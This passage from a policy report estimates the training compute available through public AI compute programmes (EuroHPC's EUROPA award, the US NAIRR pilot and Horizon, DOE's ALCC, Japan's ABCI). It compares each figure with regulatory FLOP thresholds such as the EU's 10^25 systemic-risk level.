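This is about as much compute as 940 GH200s would provide running all year, and slightly less than the 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP that EuroLingua-GPT received two years earlier.

The inputs are fairly reliable. EuroHPC JU's *Two new EuroHPC systems join TOP500* (2026) rounds JUPITER to about 24,000 GPUs, and using that figure would raise the total by 1%. Including EuroHPC's smaller machines, which have few GPUs, would add another percent or two. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers* gives the sparse speed for Leonardo, and using it would inflate the estimate for the whole award by 14%.

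The meaning of "total capacity" matters much more, because EuroHPC controls at most half of the time on its large machines. If the award is 2.5% of that half, every figure in the last column of the table halves.

The compute in the award also depends on how EuroHPC measures the 2.5%. It could reserve that share of each machine, or add up all the GPU-hours and let the consortium use 2.5% of them on any machine. The call allows "one or more" supercomputers. Across all four machines, 2.5% comes to 11.8 million GPU-hours a year, which would provide far more compute on JUPITER than on Leonardo.

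New machines could raise the total further. Arrhenius, a Swedish system already open to users, has about a fifteenth of JUPITER's speed on the standard supercomputing benchmark. Alice Recoque, in France, is the second of the two exascale machines that EuroHPC JU (2026) says it has procured. The last row of the next table assumes that Alice Recoque matches JUPITER's 16-bit speed and is available all year. That speed may be too low for a newer machine, but assuming full-year availability is generous.

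| Reading of the award | 2.5% of all machine time, FLOP | 2.5% of EuroHPC's half, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of each of the four machines | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| The same GPU-hours, all spent on JUPITER | 1.7 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| The same GPU-hours, all spent on Leonardo | 6.1 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Four machines plus Arrhenius and Alice Recoque | 2.0 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 |

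The second column is more likely to be right, because EuroHPC can only award time that it controls, and it already calculates its limits for companies and scientific AI projects as percentages of its own share. In that column, the award stays below 10^25 FLOP in every row, though only just in the last. EuroHPC's capacity would have to grow by about 70% for an award from its half to reach the threshold, which would take around 10,500 of NVIDIA's newest-generation GPUs.

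Growth on that scale is possible, but it may come too late for the award. EuroHPC chose a supplier for LUMI-AI only in August 2026, so that machine will probably contribute little before the award ends. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*, reports 800 exaFLOP/s of new AI capacity across the continent. Vendors usually quote such totals for low-precision arithmetic with sparsity, so the dense 16-bit speed could be between 100 and 200 exaFLOP/s. That would be about three to five times the speed of the four machines in the table, but it is unclear how many of the 35 supercomputers will belong to EuroHPC.

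Utilisation could also move the result across the threshold. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP estimate falls to 7.3 × 10^24 at 25% utilisation and rises to 1.5 × 10^25 at 50%. The narrower estimate of 5.9 × 10^24 stays below the threshold at either level. Training in 8-bit arithmetic on JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 could raise the narrower estimate to at most 1.0 × 10^25, and the real gain would be smaller. The 2.5% share of EuroHPC capacity is also a maximum, so the award could provide less compute than estimated.

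### Why active parameters are what count

The model's size gives a second way to estimate its training compute, but models with 400 billion parameters can require very different amounts of arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters are in parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. The other experts are not used for that token, so the 6 × parameters × tokens rule counts only the active parameters.

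Inactive parameters still take up memory. In a common set-up, training requires about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight and the records used to adjust it. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore need 8 terabytes, which would fill 125 of MareNostrum 5's 64-gigabyte GPUs before the model had processed any text. The total parameter count affects how many GPUs a run must use at once, while the active count determines how many FLOP it takes.

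*Soofi*, from EUROPA partner Fraunhofer IIS, describes a smaller model, Soofi S, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Training it on 27 trillion tokens took 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than Prelude 9B took, although Soofi S has more than three times as many parameters. Counting all 30 billion parameters instead of only the active ones would give 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times too much.

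The EUROPA model will have about 500 billion total parameters, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). The consortium does not appear to have announced how many of them will be active or how much text the model will be trained on. The table compares two dense models with two mixture-of-experts designs. One of the mixture-of-experts designs has a tenth of its parameters active, the same share as Soofi S. The other is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B, whose name indicates 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones.

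| Design | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | FLOP on 27 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion | 400 billion | 4.2 trillion | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| Dense, 500 billion | 500 billion | 3.3 trillion | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| Mixture of experts, 500 billion, a tenth active | 50 billion | 33 trillion | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 2.8 × 10^24 |

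A dense model of 400 billion parameters would pass the threshold early in its training. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total but only 17 billion active parameters would need 98 trillion training tokens to reach it, nearly three times the highest credible count among the Commission's examples. The 400 billion figure is therefore almost no help in predicting whether EUROPA's model will count as a systemic risk.

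The award is also too small to train a dense model of this size. Training a dense 400-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, the number Domyn recently used for a model a hundredth as large, would take 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than five times the narrower estimate of the award and nearly three times the broader one. Given the compute on offer, the organisers can hardly have meant the arithmetic of a dense model by "computational capacity", though the call's phrase could be read that way.

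With 27 trillion tokens, the compute in the narrower estimate could train a model with about 36 billion active parameters, and the broader estimate one with about 72 billion. Training would reach 10^25 FLOP at 62 billion active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model that used all the compute in the broader estimate could therefore exceed the threshold, but the consortium could easily stay below it by activating fewer experts per token. The consortium will also need some of the hours for trial runs and post-training.

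### The reported cluster of 6,000 Blackwell chips

Some accounts mention a second source of compute for EUROPA. FoxxeLabs' *Europe's EUROPA Consortium Wins €300M Frontier AI Challenge with Multilingual Foundation Model*, a news summary, mentions a dedicated cluster of 6,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Neither the Commission nor Domyn mentioned such a cluster, or the €300 million in the headline, when they announced the award. That figure would value the compute at €25 or more per GPU-hour, many times the usual price.

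There is better evidence that Domyn is building a large machine of its own. When it announced the award, Domyn (2026) described a supercomputer under construction with NVIDIA and the United Arab Emirates. A year earlier, NVIDIA (2025) had named Domyn among the companies planning to deploy Blackwell systems in Europe. In *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, Trabucchi reports that, according to Domyn, the machine is called Colosseum and will exceed 115 exaFLOP/s.

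This speed of 115 exaFLOP/s fits the rumoured 6,000 chips if it refers to 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. A Blackwell chip then reaches about 20,000 TFLOP/s, so 5,750 chips would be enough. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the same speed would take about 46,000. The 6,000 chips are therefore probably Colosseum, which Domyn has been developing for its own business. There is no first-hand evidence that Domyn has set the machine aside for EUROPA.

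If Domyn trained on Colosseum, the public award would be a minor part of its compute. At 2,500 TFLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 6,000 Blackwell chips would provide 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, about 16 times the broader estimate of the EuroHPC award. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. Whether Domyn trains on Colosseum therefore matters more for the thresholds than the uncertainty about the 2.5%. However, the competition's terms describe training on EuroHPC machines, and Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has argued that those machines are sufficient.

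### Progress since June and the case that the award is too small

A week after the award, Sharka told Reuters that Domyn would release the model within a year. The consortium would train it from scratch and make it fully reproducible. He also expected the first agreements for government data within weeks. 葉 reports that, as of late October, the release was still planned for 2027.

The schedule may reduce the compute available for the model. If EuroHPC spreads the hours evenly over the year and Domyn finishes training after six months, the run can use at most half of the hours. That would be 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP on the narrower estimate, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used.

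Domyn has meanwhile gained experience on one of the machines, Leonardo, by training Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it released on 20 October. Training on 13 trillion tokens works out at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 600,000 GPU-hours, which is about 5% of the narrower estimate for the EUROPA award.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 43 times the broader estimate of the EUROPA award and 85 times the narrower one. Portugal's research funding agency, FCT, was therefore wrong by a wide margin on compute when it wrote in *European Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that the award guarantees conditions comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models.

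Sharka made a more careful argument, telling Marchandon that training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users, and that EuroHPC already gives Europe what it needs for training. In *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), Domyn repeated the distinction and accepted that serving a model at that scale would require huge new infrastructure. But training can take far less compute than serving and still need far more than this award provides. If all four machines worked on nothing else for a year, they would provide 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training took. EUROPA gets at most a fortieth of that, unless its hours are concentrated on the faster machines or new ones arrive in time.

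Little published criticism seems to address the size of the award directly, but EU planners have made a similar point about the size of the machines themselves. According to a 2025 document published by the Council of the EU, the next generation of frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful existing facilities have. If JUPITER is the baseline, that means 70,000 to 94,000 GPUs, compared with the equivalent of 940 for EUROPA.

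*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, focuses on securing access to foreign frontier models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Supporters of EUROPA could answer that DeepSeek-V3 came close to the state of the art in 2025 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the narrower estimate of the award, and that training methods have improved since. A useful open model in 24 languages is therefore a realistic goal, but outperforming the leading models of 2027, which the competition's brief nearly requires, would take an unusually large advantage in data or algorithms.

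## The US NAIRR pilot: no formal ceiling and a small pool

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives researchers and teachers in the United States free time on federally funded supercomputers and on cloud services that companies donate. Unlike the UK's programme, it sets no general ceiling on research awards. But hundreds of projects share a modest number of GPUs, so a typical award is probably a few times 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. In 2026 the pilot began to turn into a permanent programme. Horizon, a new academic supercomputer in Texas that also takes NAIRR projects, offers awards of up to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP through its own call.

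### From proposal to award

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and with companies including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Government Executive (2026), it was due to expire in January 2026.

In at most three pages, applicants describe their goal, calculate the compute they need and show that their team can use it. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful projects to machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that the committee may change the machine or the number of hours. Projects have 12 months to use their hours, twice as long as in the first call.

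Universities, non-profits and government agencies can apply, as can start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. All of them must make their results public, so a company that wanted to keep its model private would have to train it elsewhere.

### What the rules say about size

The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions* said there were "no defined upper limits" on requests, whether for one machine or several combined. It advised applicants to choose a single machine unless their project specifically needed more. If a good proposal needed more time than its chosen machine had left, the organisers would move it to another, subject to availability.

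By September 2025, one new type of award, the start-up project, had a capped number of hours. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training session for applicants, describes it as lasting up to three months on one machine, with a decision within two weeks. The session's slides mention no maximum for a full research project, and neither do those of Dahan and colleagues four months later.

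Some providers set their own rules, including a few minimums. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wanted projects that needed at least 20% of Summit, an older supercomputer. NVIDIA gave each of its projects at least four DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs per server, that minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, or 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP on A100s.

A shortage of resources has limited awards more than any rule has. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director said reviewers had approved 50 but there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

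### CSET's estimate of the early pool

CSET calculated its August 2024 total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for all the pilot's projects from each machine's peak speed. It divided that speed by the machine's number of nodes or GPUs, then multiplied the result by the time listed for the machine in the pilot's online project list.

The list, which CSET consulted in June 2024, showed about 3.3 million hours, some in node-hours and some in GPU-hours. CSET left out 750,000 of them because the list did not assign them to a particular machine. If those hours provided as much compute on average as the rest, including them would raise the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

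At 40% utilisation, rather than the full speed CSET assumed, the pool is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10^24 with the missing hours included. The first figure is about an eighth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and less than the UK now offers to a single project. If the first 35 projects had shared the whole pool, the average award would have been 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Any projects added to the list before June would lower that average.

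The pilot received a small share of the machines' time. At their combined peak speed, which CSET calculated as 3.77 exaFLOP/s, the machines could have performed 3.2 × 10^24 operations in ten days. CSET compared this speed to that of 5,000 H100s, which is correct only for the slower plug-in card. It equals the speed of about 3,800 of the server version.

The estimate covers a set of machines that no longer exists. CSET counted six resources available in April 2024. Summit, which was due to close that October, provided 87.5% of their combined speed, and the other five together had the speed of fewer than 500 H100s. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) still gives the old total, 3.77 exaFLOPS, as the programme's capacity in September 2026 and attributes it to NSF.

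### The pool since 2024

There appears to be no later estimate of the total in FLOP, but the list of machines that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 gives an upper limit. The table shows how much training compute each machine's newer GPUs could provide in 12 months, the longest a project can last, if they ran nothing else.

| Machine | GPUs | FLOP in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Vista (Texas) | 608 GH200s | 7.6 × 10^24 |
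| DeltaAI (Illinois) | 456 H100-class | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| Expanse AI (San Diego) | 136 H100s | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Delta (Illinois) | 400 A100s | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Jetstream2 (Indiana) | 360 A100s | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Bridges-2 (Pittsburgh) | 80 H100s | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Anvil AI (Purdue) | 80 H100s | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Anvil (Purdue) | 64 A100s | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Lonestar6 (Texas) | 48 A100s | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Together | 2,232 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

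None of these machines could train a model with 10^25 FLOP within the life of a project, even if that project had exclusive use of the machine. Vista would come closest, reaching about three quarters of the threshold. All 1,360 H100-class GPUs together would need seven months, and they are spread across five sites. NAIRR also shares the machines with other programmes, so its actual pool must be much smaller than the table's total.

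Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or 360 a year. If they had shared all the GPUs in the table equally, each would have received 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The figure for Bridges-2 is similar. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), which runs the machine, 30 NAIRR projects had time on it in June 2025. An equal split of its 80 H100s and 264 older V100s for a year would have given each project 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, again assuming that NAIRR had the whole machine.

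Donated cloud time adds to the pool, but its availability changes. In 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. This donation, worth 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, was slightly larger than everything CSET had counted a year earlier, once CSET's estimate is adjusted to 40% utilisation. But the company meant the hours for many teams, and if 20 projects shared them equally, each would get 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP. By September 2025, the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds had stopped taking new NAIRR projects.

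Companies can also work closely with a few selected projects through the Deep Partnerships track. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits this way, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. At an illustrative $3 per H100-hour, the full $3.5 million would buy 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Individual awards and requests

The pilot publishes the name of each project's leader and the resources the project received. For a sense of scale, the table converts one well-documented award, NVIDIA's minimum, and three requests that Michael and Middelkoop used to teach applicants. All conversions assume A100s.

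| Award or request | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final project for a class of 150 students | 3,000 on half a GPU | 6.7 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| NVIDIA's minimum, four servers for a month | 23,000 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Request for Anvil | 50,000 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Request for Lonestar6, 18,000 node-hours | 72,000 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Hubble | 200,000 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 0.9% |

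The Anvil request, which Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, shows how research projects divide up their hours. The team wanted to train models 200 times in different configurations, half on Anvil and half on Voyager, a San Diego machine with Intel's AI chips. Training the model once took about 500 hours on an A100, so each run would use 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1% of the requested Anvil hours.

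They present the larger Lonestar6 request as a poor one. The applicants cited experiments that took 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours each, then asked for 18,000 node-hours without showing how they got from one figure to the other. NAIRR has no formal ceiling, but its reviewers check this arithmetic, so a team asking for a very large allocation would have to show that it needs the hours and, ideally, that it has run something on a similar scale before.

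Some teams also have compute from outside the programme. MIST, a family of chemistry models from the University of Michigan, used a cluster of 40 GPUs from a NAIRR allocation. NVIDIA reports that the developers had another 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a Department of Energy machine with A100s. Those hours amount to 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as the whole Hubble award.

### Hubble: 21 models from one award

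Hubble is a set of language models built to study memorisation, a model's tendency to repeat passages from its training text. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems trained the models on NVIDIA's cloud. According to the NAIRR pilot's *Current Opportunities* page, the pilot made the project possible.

The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they added planted material such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They found that a model memorises a planted passage less well when the rest of the training text is larger, and that it can forget passages that appear only early in training. This comparison requires many similar models, so the team had a reason to divide its hours instead of training one large model.

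Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, report using about 200,000 A100 hours. They had sole use of eight servers with eight GPUs each, so this equals about 130 days of continuous use. They also give the GPU-hours needed to train each size of model on 100 billion tokens. The table is based on the assumption that training on 500 billion tokens took five times as many.

| Parameters | Tokens | Models trained | GPU-hours per model | FLOP per model |
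|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 14 | 1,130 | 7.2 × 10^20 |
| 1.2 billion | 500 billion | 2 | 5,650 | 3.6 × 10^21 |
| 8.3 billion | 100 billion | 3 | 7,620 | 5.0 × 10^21 |
| 8.3 billion | 500 billion | 2 | 38,100 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

For the largest models, the calculation is:

6 × 8.3 × 10^9 parameters × 500 × 10^9 tokens = 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Training one such model would have occupied all 64 GPUs for 25 days. Its training compute is 2.5 times the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, a quarter of the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model, and 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold.

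The figures are another check on the standard conversion, which assumes 40% utilisation. Training an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 5.0 × 10^21 FLOP, and 7,620 hours on an A100 at full speed would produce 8.6 × 10^21, so the run achieved 58% utilisation. A small dense model on a dedicated cluster with fast connections is close to the ideal case for utilisation.

But the 21 models used only about 126,000 of the 200,000 hours. The rest presumably went into early experiments, slower versions of the set-up, evaluation and idle time. Together the models took 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 36% of what the chips could have done in 200,000 hours. The standard conversion gives 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a good estimate for the whole project but more than three times the compute of its largest model.

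With the same hours and efficiency, the team could have used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a single model. That would have exceeded the EU's 10^23 indicator but been less than a quarter of Prelude 9B's training compute.

### The permanent programme and Horizon

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The centre will coordinate the providers, build a single national portal, support users and move the parts of the pilot that worked into the permanent programme. NSF counts more than 800 research projects so far. It named no new award sizes in its announcement.

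The money pays for operations and coordination, and the centre may not use it to buy machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call. The money will therefore not enlarge the pool directly.

New capacity comes from a separate NSF project of more than $400 million, which includes Horizon. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that Horizon's 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs were working and that researchers would soon get access. At about 2,500 TFLOP/s each, the GPUs could provide 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, six times the total for all the GPUs in the table of NAIRR machines. If Horizon did nothing else, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

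Horizon does have a ceiling. TACC's *LCCF Allocations* page sets out the first call, which offered between 125,000 and 500,000 service units for six months. One unit is an hour on a node with two Blackwell GPUs, so the largest award is one million GPU-hours:

1,000,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,500 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The smallest award is 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit in MIRI's draft, and any award above 139,000 units could exceed that limit. At 25% utilisation, a project would need 222,000 units to reach the limit. TACC expects most requests to be far below the maximum and will substantially cut awards for lower-ranked proposals.

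A Horizon award of this size cannot reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Even with the full speedup from 8-bit training and 50% utilisation, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The faster 4-bit mode on Blackwell chips could in principle take a run past the threshold, but developers would have to do nearly all of the arithmetic in it.

TACC plans to switch to year-long awards later but has not said how large they will be. If the monthly hours stayed the same, the maximum would double to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A project at 50% utilisation could then reach 10^25 FLOP with only a modest gain from 8-bit training.

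These limits apply to TACC's own call. Researchers can also get time on Horizon through NAIRR, but TACC does not allow anyone to lead a Horizon project from each route at the same time. Granted describes a Deep Partnership that gives selected teams access to thousands of Horizon's GPUs, but it does not give the number of hours. Running 2,000 GPUs would pass 10^24 FLOP in six days and 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. A NAIRR award above 10^24 FLOP is therefore realistic on Horizon. An award above 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.4 million units, which is nearly three times the most that TACC offers in its own call and about 8% of what the GPU nodes can supply in a year.

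### Larger awards outside NAIRR

The most powerful public machines in the United States belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), and researchers get access to them through other programmes. One of these, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), does cap requests for each machine. DOE rejects any preliminary proposal that exceeds the cap, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* page.

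| Machine | Largest request, node-hours | GPUs per node | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 2 million | 6 Max 1550s | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Frontier | 2 million | 4 MI250Xs | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Perlmutter | 300,000 | 4 A100s | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Polaris | 150,000 | 4 A100s | 2.7 × 10^23 |

The ceiling on Aurora is 40% above the EU's threshold and about 160 times the Hubble award. A project that received the maximum would have to use at least 70% of its hours on a single training run to reach 10^25 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, the whole award would provide only 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

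## Japan's ABCI: limits on reservations and a minimum size for frontier projects

ABCI is a supercomputer for AI research run by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry funds it, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026). Users normally pay for their time, so ABCI has no free award per project and no award ceiling. Its operator does limit the size of each job and reservation, and how much time a group can buy. The largest ordinary job can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard conversion. A programme for frontier models, planned to run from July 2026, sets a minimum project size, which converts to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The operator has stated no maximum.

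### What a point buys

The current machine, ABCI 3.0, has 766 nodes with eight H200s each, according to ABCI's system overview, so one node-hour is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a single model on the whole machine would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 48 days.

AIST Solutions, a company owned by AIST, sells time on ABCI in points. In the fee list for fiscal year 2024, a whole node costs 7.5 points an hour if the job waits in the queue, or 270 points a day if the user reserves the node, which is 50% more. A single GPU costs 1.5 points an hour, which is 60% more per GPU than a full node at the queued rate.

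A point cost 220 yen including tax in fiscal year 2024, which ended in March 2025. AIST Solutions can change the price every year, but ABCI's price history lists 200 yen before tax for every year from 2018 to 2024 except 2022, when it was 10% lower. At 220 yen per point, a GPU-hour costs 206 yen in the queue and 309 yen with a reservation. The yen figures below all use the 220-yen price, so they could be somewhat off for 2026.

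Since April 2025, these rates have applied only to what AIST Solutions calls development acceleration use, and other users pay more. According to ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use*, the work must involve cutting-edge AI, and the user must publish a report on the results each year. The user must also be a university, another public institution or a non-profit, or have public research funding for the project. In fiscal year 2024, small and medium-sized companies could qualify without such funding, but AIST Solutions then dropped that option, so a start-up with only private money now pays the standard rate.

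The ABCI (2024) terms of use required every user organisation to be based in Japan and every project to serve research, development, evaluation or training. Applicants also had to show that they could pay and that their work would not harm the public interest. None of the conditions concerned training FLOP or a model's capabilities. AIST Solutions revised the terms in March 2026 (ABCI, 2026).

### Limits on a job or reservation

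ABCI's user guide, *Job Execution*, sets separate limits for on-demand jobs, spot jobs and reservations. On-demand jobs are for short interactive work such as testing code. Spot jobs wait in a queue until enough nodes are free. A reservation guarantees a group its nodes for a fixed number of days.

| Type of use | Largest size, node-hours | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand job on several nodes | 12 | 96 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
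| Reservation, congested conditions | 5,376 | 43,000 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Reservation, normal conditions | 10,752 | 86,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Spot job | 21,504 | 172,000 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

A spot job can use at most 128 nodes for at most 168 hours, so a developer can train on 1,024 H200s for a week before the job has to stop. That provides more compute than the EU's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model, but less than half of Prelude 9B's training compute.

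A training run can exceed the limit on a single job, because the next job can resume from a saved copy of the model. Five spot jobs of the maximum size would pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Passing 10^25 FLOP would take 41 such jobs, which would last more than nine months even with no waiting between them.

Waits could be long. A sample status listing dated 5 February 2026 in the user guide shows no vacant nodes, with 764 of the 766 fully occupied or unavailable. Users can pay 50% more to move a spot job up the queue.

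Reservations avoid the queue but are smaller. A group can hold at most 32 nodes at once, and no reservation can exceed 60 days. Groups usually reach their node-hour limit well before then. Under the congestion setting, that limit is 5,376 node-hours, enough for 32 nodes for a week or three nodes for 60 days. The normal setting would allow 32 nodes for two weeks or seven nodes for 60 days.

AIST Solutions introduced the congestion setting on 28 October 2025. According to ABCI's *Notice Regarding Changes to the Number of Reservation Nodes* (2025), the setting halved the node-hours allowed per reservation and cut the number of nodes that all groups together could reserve from 640 to 96. AIST Solutions planned to restore the normal values by 30 March 2026. But in August 2026 the user guide still listed the halved limit of 5,376 node-hours, and its total was even lower, at 64 nodes. Either the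 congestion setting has outlasted its planned end or the guide is out of date. If the guide is right, two groups reserving 32 nodes each would take all the nodes available for ordinary reservations.

In their 2024 description of ABCI 3.0, Takano and colleagues had instead planned to relax the limits on nodes per job, node-hours per job and reservation length so that the machine could support more demanding research.

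#### Booking one reservation after another

AIST Solutions does not accept requests to extend a reservation, but the user guide has no rule against booking another to follow it. Bookings open 30 days ahead, each reservation ends at 9:30 a.m., and the next can start at 10:00. A group that found free nodes every week could therefore keep a training run going with a half-hour break between reservations.

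A group using 32 nodes would need 115 days, or 17 weekly reservations, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Service in fiscal year 2026 began on 30 April, and points expire on 30 March 2027. A group that held 32 nodes for that whole period could perform only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit of 32 nodes per group therefore matters more than the node-hour limit in keeping ordinary reservations below 10^25 FLOP.

Some users evidently get more than 32 nodes. In January 2025, ABCI (2025) warned that few nodes would be open to ordinary reservations because special programmes had priority. A sample queue listing in the user guide shows one reservation of 204 nodes and another of 191, though both have placeholder names and may be invented. A group that held 204 nodes for six months could reach 10^25 FLOP.

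### Limits on buying points

In fiscal year 2024, a group could hold up to 600,000 unspent points, enough for 640,000 GPU-hours in the queue (9.1 × 10^23 FLOP) or 427,000 with reservations (6.1 × 10^23 FLOP). It could buy more after spending some. AIST Solutions announced that a limit on purchases would apply for 2026 but did not yet give the amount (ABCI, 2026).

Demand in 2025 led ABCI to ration compute much more strictly. From 21 August, a new group could buy only 2,000 points (ABCI, 2025). These would cover about 2,100 GPU-hours at the discounted queue rate, or 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a third of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

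Existing groups had to spend more than half of their points before buying more. They could then add 2,000 points, or a larger number if the points they had spent still made up at least half of all the points they had bought, including the new ones. For example, a group with 20,000 points that had spent 15,000 could buy another 10,000. A purchase of more than 2,000 points could therefore at most double a group's total. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 658,000 points in the queue, so a new group would have needed at least nine further purchases to buy that many.

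No group had time for this, because AIST Solutions stopped selling points on 30 September 2025, six months before the end of the fiscal year. According to ABCI (2025), it also stopped accepting new groups and renewals, and referred users to Japanese commercial cloud providers. It attributed the unexpected demand mainly to the public sector.

ABCI ended sales early again the next year. On 30 October 2026, six months after service began, it announced that it would stop issuing points for fiscal year 2026.

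Once sales close, a group's remaining balance limits all the training it can do before April. If the old cap of 600,000 points still applied, a group with a full balance could not reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It also could not usually save its points for a larger run the next year, because unused points normally expire on 30 March without a refund. The 2024 terms allowed a group to carry points over only in special cases, such as a breakdown that kept the machine closed for more than 20 days up to that date.

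### Large projects accepted in 2024

AIST has also run programmes for projects that exceed the ordinary limits, some of which offer many GPUs for a very short time. On ABCI-Q, a separate AIST machine for quantum computing and AI, about two projects per round can each use up to 1,024 GPUs for 48 hours, according to AIST's *ABCI-Q グランドチャレンジ* (2026). If the GPUs are H100s, this is 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP per project.

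The best evidence on large, long awards comes from a 2024 programme on the previous machine, ABCI 2.0. ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program* offered 120 nodes of eight A100s each for up to 140 days. Applicants had to show that their projects could not run under the normal limits, and an expert panel judged proposals on impact, public value and feasibility. AIST announced the accepted projects on 31 May 2024, according to ABCI's *News Archive*. The table converts their awards into compute using the standard A100's peak speed.

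| Organisation | Project | Nodes | Days | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST | Japanese language model, by further training of an existing one | 36 | 140 | 968,000 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | Building Japanese training data and finding settings for training on it | 32 | 100 | 614,000 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| ELYZA | Japanese language model with more knowledge and longer context | 40 | 70 | 538,000 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
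| AIST | Model for speech and other sound | 20 | 70 | 269,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| AIST | Image generator designed to avoid ethical problems with training data | 40 | 21 | 161,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| RIKEN | Foundation model for science | 2 | 140 | 54,000 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

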